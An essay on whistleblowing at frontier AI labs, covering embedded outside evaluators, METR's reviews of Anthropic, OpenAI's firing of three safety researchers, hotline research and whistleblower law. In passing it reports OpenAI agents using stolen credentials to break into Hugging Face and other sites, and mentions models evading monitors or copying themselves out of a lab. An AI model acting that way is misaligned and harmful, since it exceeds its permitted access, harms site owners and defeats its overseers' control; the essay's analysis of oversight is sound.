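The scopes differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. An evaluator on either project might well discover that the company had skipped a test of whether a model evades monitoring. But an employee worried about something outside these scopes, such as theft of model weights, might find that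 no assessor has the access to check it.

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that a company should have time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. Like an embargo on disclosing a software vulnerability, this delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes much less sense when the problem is that the company broke a promise.

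Critics doubt that these arrangements give evaluators enough access or power. NPR reported that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves credit for starting the programme voluntarily, but says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it does not meet that promise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He also questions METR's independence, because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

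Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator but Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. But he wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's new terms. The right to publish without a veto gives METR some power that he did not take into account, and Anthropic would have to explain why if it ended the arrangement. The social ties are harder to discount because they could make an evaluator slower to think badly of a lab, although they might also make employees more willing to talk to the evaluator.

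### Verdicts on evidence that nobody else can see

METR can publish conclusions drawn from secret evidence without revealing the evidence. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

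Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review therefore learn that the omitted examples concerned monitoring and made it look weaker, but they don't get details that would help someone evade it.

The reviewers also describe their work as fairly lightweight and say they relied entirely on Anthropic's report. They began before the October agreement, so Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication. To Anthropic's credit, it did neither, and although METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, the review's conclusions stayed the same. Still, when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows and can't tell how many harsher ones it would have blocked.

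A second assessment shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

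Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Under the agreement, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without giving it away.

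A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

That leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different figure from it. Giving a second organisation the same access would test the conclusion without revealing anything to competitors. Anthropic's scaling policy partly provides for this. When a risk report covers a sufficiently capable model and redactions have removed important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly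 complete version. The reviewer will be asked to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they affected any serious disagreement with the company.

A public verdict from an evaluator may be enough for the engineer. METR could write that it had examined the log and found that the lab used a model for two weeks without running a test it had promised. Readers would then not have to rely on an anonymous employee's word. If the lab insisted on removing the finding, an evaluator working under METR's terms at Anthropic could still tell the public that the lab had redacted something important.

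## Do private channels work in practice?

Frontier labs have published very little about what happens to their staff's private reports. The best evidence on hotlines therefore comes from other industries, where researchers have counted reports, lawsuits and dismissals. The most prominent test of private channels at an AI lab is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and the two sides still disagree about what the researchers did wrong.

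### Busy hotlines and quiet ones

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared how heavily employees used a company's internal reporting system with that company's legal troubles over three years. They used records of nearly two million reports from staff at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The records came from NAVEX, the company behind Anthropic's reporting tool.

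Companies whose internal reporting systems were used more had fewer legal problems. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average company and one with more use than five in six others, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less money paid in settlements.

Companies with more internal complaints faced fewer lawsuits, although one might expect wrongdoing to increase both. This result suggests that some hotlines receive few complaints because staff don't trust them.

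A correlation between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Managers who listen may get more reports, because staff think reporting is worth the trouble, and may also break fewer laws for reasons unrelated to the hotline. If so, installing the same system at a company whose managers don't listen might achieve nothing. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a law forced some of them to improve their systems.

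How far the result applies to AI labs is also uncertain. Many hotline reports concern personnel matters such as harassment, which a compliance officer understands and can usually settle. Whether a model is trying to evade its monitors is much harder to determine. Counting lawsuits over three years would also miss the risk of a rare catastrophe that had not yet happened.

### Most people start inside

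The Ethics Resource Center, a US nonprofit that surveys workers about misconduct, found in a 2012 analysis that only 18 per cent of people who reported wrongdoing ever told anyone outside the company, and 2 per cent did so without also telling their employer.

Even people whose cases reach the government usually begin with their employer. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US securities regulator in fiscal 2021 had first raised their concerns internally, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). In 2010 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked for the company they accused, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally.

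These people all went on to the authorities, so the figures show that people try the private route but not how often it works.

Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, 22 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they faced retaliation for it. The same organisation, under a new name, found 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Actual retaliation probably did not rise that much in nine years, so the figure must depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded.

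Whistleblowers in famous cases seem to have fared worse than those in the earlier surveys. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them or significantly changed their duties, or that they had quit under duress. Beri and Baker's well-known whistleblowers fared somewhat better, though most also suffered retaliation.

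An engineer who asks a manager about a test log is more like the survey respondents than like someone who exposes a fraud, but even the lowest of these figures is more than one in five.

### How the public learned about OpenAI's agents

Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked on its inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. In a critical opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) say that OpenAI disclosed its agents' role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

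More incidents came to light in September, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch and two co-authors say that OpenAI kept at least one of these quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

The delay may have been longer than a few weeks. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had not disclosed these incidents, noting that researchers who investigated the German site thought the company knew about the incident there by June. Reuters reported that incident on September 4, so if the researchers are right, OpenAI kept it from the public for at least two months. The company may have had reasons to wait, such as finding out what its agents had done or giving the site owners time to secure their sites.

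The senator's office also asked when OpenAI had told the board's Safety and Security Committee, and what part the committee had played in the investigation. The answers would be good evidence of whether private channels work. If the committee learned of the German incident in June, information was reaching the board even though the public heard nothing. But if directors learned of it from the press, the channel meant to bring them serious safety concerns had failed.

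An outside evaluator helped the public in the case of Hugging Face. According to Chan, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The process took weeks, while a lawsuit might have taken months or years. It required OpenAI staff to talk to METR often and in detail.

### Three dismissals

On September 12 Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators employee-like access. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, according to Koch's timeline, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

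The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1 that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that day that its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

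All three worked on safety. Korbak studied monitorability, which is how well people can catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. He had helped find out why OpenAI's Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones, and he was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and also worked on the inquiry. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped run its programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

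On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied publicly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies. They denied going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Each also posted a separate account of events on X.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
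| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Directors and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, and she opened a sensitive message by accident |

Korbak said the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini reports that Korbak was given the reason only verbally.

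OpenAI could check details of Wang's account. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access to the inbox when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. Her own mail and the executive's appeared together, with nothing to distinguish them. When she opened the wrong message, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

Korbak and colleagues also responded to rumours. They denied leaking The Information's story about Astra, which they said had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also said they had not told the press about their dismissals. They had heard an allegation that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

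OpenAI responded on October 9 that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). It repeated that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. An internal memo from a research leader praised the researchers' work and denied that the company had retaliated. These details appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

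The dispute was unresolved when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarised it on October 23. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI named in November. They had also feared that OpenAI would give evaluators much less access, and people still disagree about whether the November programme gives them enough.

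### What the two sides have left out

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule prohibited sharing it. It may have decent reasons, including the privacy of former employees, the risk of a lawsuit and the sensitivity of the material. But an outsider can't tell from the phrase "breach of trust" whether the breach was serious or trivial.

The researchers have given more detail, but their letter doesn't include the messages to METR, the policies they say they followed or any written approval. Balesni says senior people supported his work. That could mean a director approved each document he shared, or only that somebody once called the project a good idea. The researchers may not have kept copies of the records that would clear them, and publishing such records could break their confidentiality agreements.

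Critics think OpenAI punished employees for contact with an evaluator it had invited in. Koch and the other two writers argue that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch's work at AIWI gives him experience of such cases but may also incline him to side with the employee. The critics' reading fits what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them. Unless the email was a pretext, it fits Wang's case less well, because her stated offence did not involve an evaluator.

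Labs also have reasonable grounds for strict rules. OpenAI has said that its work requires a high degree of trust. A lab that lets outsiders see unreleased models and private transcripts needs to know what its staff are passing on, and to whom. If ten employees each decided separately what to show METR, the lab could not keep its promises to customers or confine dangerous details to an agreed group. Its lawyers would then have good reason to recommend sharing less with evaluators. On this view, employees who ignore the agreed procedure put the arrangement at risk, even if they mean well.

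Both arguments depend on whether the researchers could have known what the rules allowed. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say that the Hugging Face inquiry was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its internal policies "in real time". If Korbak had a written instruction to send everything through a particular lawyer and ignored it, OpenAI could reasonably dismiss him. If he followed what was ordinary practice in August and the company decided in September that it had been misconduct, other employees would learn from his dismissal to avoid evaluators. It's also possible that the rules were vague but he shared something he should have known to keep private. The answer may be different for each of the three researchers.

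The timing doesn't settle why the three were fired. According to Bot Mutiny, all of them had posted on X in September about safety or in favour of slowing AI development. But by the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so speaking publicly about the pace of development can't have been enough to get someone fired. Working closely with outside evaluators was much rarer. Two of the three did so on the same inquiry, which looks suspicious, but people who handle sensitive information with outsiders every day also have more chances to break the rules on it.

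An independent reviewer could examine the evidence without publishing it. OpenAI's board hired a law firm to review Altman's 2023 dismissal, and it could ask a different firm to read the policies, the messages and the investigator's notes. Staff would learn a good deal from a short public verdict on whether each researcher had broken a written rule, and the verdict would not have to reveal the information at issue.

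The dismissals bear on whether an employee can safely use an external evaluator as a private channel. They did not test OpenAI's hotline, since in their letter the researchers describe doing assigned work with outsiders and do not describe reporting misconduct to the compliance team. Whichever side is right, staff will probably be more cautious about confiding in evaluators, because they don't know which conversations led to the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing those rules would help even if the company never explained the dismissals.

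### How private reports go wrong

**The recipient of a warning can be part of the problem.** In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Lay asked Enron's usual law firm to review her concerns, though it had worked on some of the deals she questioned. The firm concluded that a wider independent investigation was unnecessary. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

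The lawyers may have been honest. People who approved a decision tend to remember their reasons and are likely to find them persuasive when somebody complains. At an AI lab, an executive who agreed to skip a test might sincerely tell the compliance team that the test added nothing. Anthropic has a separate route for complaints about the executive in charge of its scaling policy. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does not help if the whole leadership wanted the model deployed.

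**The report identifies its author.** In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior banker he had hired. They failed, and British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018. They could punish him because banks are subject to strict whistleblowing rules. A great many people could also have written the letter.

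Employees on small teams at AI labs don't have this protection. If a manager remembers which three people on a team of eight objected in a meeting, the manager will have few people to suspect when an anonymous complaint arrives on the same subject.

**The answer can come too late.** Long delays can happen even when nobody hides anything. PHP's developers knew about a dangerous flaw for two years and could not agree on a fix. In the skipped-test case, colleagues had been using the model for two weeks before the engineer noticed. If the compliance team meets OpenAI's target for misconduct cases and gives an update 30 days after the report, the model will have been in use for more than six weeks, and the lab may have replaced it. The investigation could still lead to a better procedure, but it could no longer prevent anything that model had done.

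A reporting policy can deal with this by setting shorter deadlines for greater dangers. If a model has access to the company's systems and the test record is missing, someone could suspend that access the same day and restore it if the record turns up. A false alarm would waste a few hours' work.

**The people who receive a private warning don't have to act on it.** Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle. In July 1985 he warned managers in a memo that if the rubber seals failed, it could cause a catastrophe and kill people. On the evening of January 27, 1986, he and other engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning because cold weather might stiffen the seals. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

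Boisjoly had a private channel and used it in time, telling people who understood the subject and could have recommended against the launch. Thiokol's managers might still have passed a review like OpenAI's for safety concerns, which checks only how a company made its decision, because they had the authority to decide and had heard the engineers' evidence.

A stronger policy would require anyone who rejects a serious warning to explain why in writing, and to send both the warning and the explanation to someone outside the project before the work goes ahead. This would make warnings harder to dismiss in a hurried meeting and leave a record in case they proved right, though it wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

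A lab that fixes a problem after a confidential report may tell only the person who made it. Colleagues who hear about dismissals but not about successful reports will reasonably conclude that reporting is dangerous and useless.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers, who have sent it more than two million reports of mistakes and hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. NASA removes identifying details, alerts the aviation authorities to urgent problems and puts many of the reports in a public database, where pilots can see that others have admitted errors and that somebody read the reports.

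Several features of that system would be hard to copy. NASA neither employs the pilots nor fines the airlines, and AI labs have no comparable body. There are far more pilots than people who work on the most capable models, so removing a name from a report hides a pilot better than it would hide a lab employee. An AI version would also have to remove details that could help an attacker, which would leave little in some reports.

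### Counting successes

Suppose staff at several labs make 100 valid reports through private channels. The labs fix 80 of the problems and ignore the other 20. Five of the ignored employees go to the press, and one of the 80 successes becomes public. Newspaper readers then know of six cases, five of them failures, and may conclude that private channels fail 83 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

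The labs' own statistics could mislead in the other direction. The other 15 ignored employees said nothing more, so the labs might have marked their reports as resolved. A lab that counted only the five public disputes as failures would announce a 95 per cent success rate. In this invented example, the press makes private channels look much worse than they are and the labs make them look better, without either lying.

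Some successes of private channels stay hidden for years. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a severe storm could bring down the new Citicorp tower in New York, partly because builders had bolted joints that he had expected them to weld. He told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night. The public learned why in 1995, when The New Yorker published the story. Until then, nobody studying how companies respond to warnings could have counted this case.

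The case only partly supports secrecy. Thousands of people worked in or near the tower during the repairs, and nobody gave them the chance to stay away. Engineers have since questioned whether the danger was as great as LeMessurier thought. A public warning might have caused needless fear, but it would also have given other experts a reason to check his calculations.

The figures that AIWI wants labs to publish would make the labs' record easier to judge, especially if they included how long labs took to answer and how many employees disagreed with the outcome. A small lab might have to combine several years of figures, because a report about its only unreleased model could be traced to one team. An outside auditor could check a sample of closed cases and ask the people who made the reports whether anything had changed.

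Stubben and Welch's results suggest that heavy use of a reporting system is often a good sign, so a lab that received no reports in a year shouldn't assume that its staff had no concerns. An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they had noticed a serious problem, whom they had told and what happened next. The survey would also cover people who never used the hotline, including those who quickly settled the matter with a colleague and those who were too frightened to mention it.

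## When do ethics and law support going public?

When a private report fails, or would take too long, an employee has to decide whether to tell the public. Philosophers have proposed conditions for when doing so is right, and some legislatures have written similar conditions into law. European and British law can protect an employee who talks to a newspaper, but American law rarely protects private-company employees who do.

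### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions in the early 1980s, when American engineers were arguing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. In his view, an employee may go public if the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm, the employee has told their immediate superior without effect, and they have tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if possible.

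De George thought that going public becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial person that the danger is serious and likely. They must also have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success must be worth the personal risk.

Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account doesn't fit many of the people we call whistleblowers. They often suffer far more than we would ask of a bystander, some reveal wrongs that injure nobody, and many fail to prevent anything. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch and who testified to the presidential commission after the crew had died.

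Davis thought that people like Boisjoly speak out because they don't want to be complicit. On his account, employees who belong to an organisation voluntarily must tell the public, or a suitable representative of it, what they have learned through their work if they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong and that their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak out. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

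Suppose two employees know that a lab has given a regulator a misleading test summary. One drafted the summary, and the other works in payroll and found a copy on the printer. Under De George's conditions, both have the same duty to speak if both have the evidence, but under Davis's, only the employee who drafted the summary has that duty. The payroll employee may still choose to speak.

### Dangers that are uncertain, lawful or irreversible

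Neither philosopher was writing about AI, and the dangers that worry lab employees are hard cases for both accounts.

Many of these dangers are uncertain. Suppose an employee has good evidence of a 2 per cent chance that a model will cause an accident that kills 10,000 people. The accident isn't likely, so De George's conditions create no duty to go public, even though the expected number of deaths is 200. Judging by expected deaths would solve this problem, but it would also let anyone justify a disclosure by imagining a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth, for example, comes to about 8,000 expected deaths. A workable standard would require evidence that an impartial expert would take seriously, even if the expert thought the harm improbable.

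De George requires strong evidence only for a duty to go public, so an employee with weak evidence may still do so after trying every internal route. This seems too permissive, given how widely a false alarm can spread. Davis's conditions are stricter, because an employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be false never had a duty to speak. That is fair in hindsight, but it doesn't help an employee who has to decide before knowing whether the belief is true.

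Other dangers come from legal conduct. Both accounts cover them, because De George looks for harm and Davis for moral wrongdoing. But people who agree about the danger may disagree about whether anyone is doing wrong. Jacob Coxon thought that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. A colleague might accept his estimate of the risk and still think Anthropic was acting as well as anyone could. On Davis's account, Coxon might then have a duty to speak that his colleague did not have. Resigning might not end that duty, since the models he helped train would still be in use.

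De George's order, in which employees report internally before going public, is hard to follow when the danger is irreversible. If a model might copy itself out of the lab this week, an employee can't wait for the next quarterly board meeting. Davis sets no order, so his account allows early disclosure but gives little help in choosing whom to tell.

Publishing a secret is irreversible too, and neither list includes a condition about the harm that the disclosure itself might do to strangers. This omission mattered little for cars and rockets, because a warning about a fuel tank is of little use to a criminal. For AI, the lists need a further condition that the employee should reveal no more than the public needs to understand the danger, and should leave out any method that someone could use to cause it.

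### Laws that follow the same order

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 comes close to turning De George's order into law. It protects people who report internally or to an authority, and adds conditions for anyone who tells the public. Under Article 15, a person who makes a public disclosure qualifies for protection in any of these situations:

- They reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
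- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy evidence or because the authority is involved in the breach.

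A company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to respond. An authority has the same limits, or up to six months to respond where the case justifies it. An employee who tried the company first and then an authority might wait about six and a half months before going public, or nine and a half in a complicated case. A lab could replace the model twice in that time. Much of the protection for AI employees who go public therefore depends on the exception for irreversible damage, which spares them the delay that De George's conditions would impose.

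The directive also addresses the objection about unnecessary disclosure. Article 21 lifts liability for breaking confidentiality only if the person had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. This protection can cover even trade secrets, on the same condition. An employee who published a test's whole procedure to show that nobody had run the test would have trouble meeting that condition.

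Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that act since August 2, 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes that the European Commission had already opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches anonymously to the AI Office. The protection has two large gaps for frontier labs. The danger must involve a breach of the rules or conduct that defeats their purpose, so a lawful danger may not count. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the act covers a model that only staff use.

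Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a broader range of disclosures, including reports of a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. Its requirements get stricter as the audience widens. To tell an employer, the worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. To tell a regulator on the official list, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's remit.

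A worker who goes to a newspaper must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must usually have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have reasonable grounds to expect retaliation for doing so. If no listed regulator covers the subject, a reasonable fear that the employer will hide or destroy evidence also meets this requirement. The requirement does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but the disclosure must still be reasonable.

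A contract can't override these rights, which should matter to the Google DeepMind researchers in London who complain about limits on what they may say. But the rights may not protect everything they want to say, because British courts require a protected disclosure to contain facts. "The industry is moving too fast" is probably too general, but "The lab used this model for two weeks without the test it had promised" would probably be specific enough.

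European human rights law can protect some disclosures of lawful conduct. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist documents on large companies' legal tax arrangements, and Luxembourg fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression because the public interest in the arrangements outweighed the harm to the firm.

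### American law, recipient by recipient

In the United States, an employee's protection depends mainly on who receives the information.

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for people at frontier labs. The section, as reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), forbids retaliation against an employee who tells a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of a law or regulation. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety testers. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) lists the same version as current.

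Section 1102.5 does not cover a danger that breaks no law. It also does not stop a company from acting against an employee who reveals trade secrets.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, fills part of the first gap. Its whistleblower sections protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That would include many safety researchers but probably not an engineer who only uses the model. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes that narrowed who qualifies.

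One of the two things a covered employee may report is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A model that was very good at teaching people to make ordinary explosives would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, however many people it endangered.

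SB 53 also protects reports of violations of its rules for developers, regardless of how many deaths could result. These violations include a large developer's failure to keep a promise in its published safety framework. An employee who falls outside SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee can report such a violation under section 1102.5, which covers violations of any statute. SB 53 expressly preserves that right.

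The permitted recipients are the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, and another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send the person who made a report a monthly update. It must share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but a report does not go to any officer or director accused in it. The monthly update is more than OpenAI promises in its own policy when it treats a missing test as a safety concern.

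SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly account of the reports the office reviews, which may provide the first official figures on how insiders use the law.

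Federal law gives people immunity from trade secret claims when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings under seal and extends to contractors, according to the text in govinfo's *Economic espionage*. The text does not mention claims for breach of contract. The immunity also does not excuse someone who obtained the material illegally, so an employee should not break into a colleague's files to gather more evidence.

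An employee who reports to the securities regulator that a lab has misled investors can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the regulator collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, notes that total awards fell to $60 million in fiscal 2025. The Justice Department runs a separate programme that pays only for reports of misconduct it doesn't already know about. Debevoise warns that this encourages employees to go to the government before going to their employer, the reverse of De George's order.

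None of these laws protects a lab employee who gives information to a journalist. The First Amendment restricts the government rather than private employers. California's shield law helps reporters refuse to name a source, but it does not stop an employer from trying to identify the source.

The law gives limited protection to some speech that reveals no secrets. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, sometimes including what they tell the press, but it often would not cover a warning about catastrophe. California also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might protect someone who publicly supports an AI bill. Neither law reliably protects an employee who hands over confidential material such as a test log.

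Congress has given federal employees more legal protection. Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, learned in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights during a hijacking alert. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. The agency reversed the decision within 24 hours of the story. It later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could cover his disclosure, because an agency regulation had prohibited it but no statute had. MacLean had followed De George's sequence of steps almost exactly, but that law would not have protected him at a private lab.

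### The federal bill

Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May of that year. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company that develops or uses AI if they report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them. The protection would cover reports to people inside the company, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the press.

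The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections were still only a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote on them. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three newer bills on frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would survive if one of them passed.

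In July, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) supported the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but listed weaknesses. The bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately could let a company defend itself by pointing to almost any response. For example, a lab that skipped a test might run it late and argue that it had dealt with the danger. The bill also does not cover staff of outside evaluators, who have no contract of their own with the lab they examine.

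Gitau and colleagues also recommend protecting public disclosure when earlier reports have failed, the danger is imminent and serious, or official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. These conditions are close to those in Article 15. But Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the same month, advise against such a provision because it is "unprecedented in the US". Ganz and Koch also helped write the Gitau document, so they probably doubt that Congress would accept the provision, rather than that it would be right. MacLean's case shows that there is a precedent, at least for government employees.

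| Law | Protects reports to a manager | Protects reports to the government | Protects disclosure to the press | Covers a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | If Article 15's conditions hold | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, to a suitable listed regulator | If stricter conditions hold | Yes, for health, safety and the environment |
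| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
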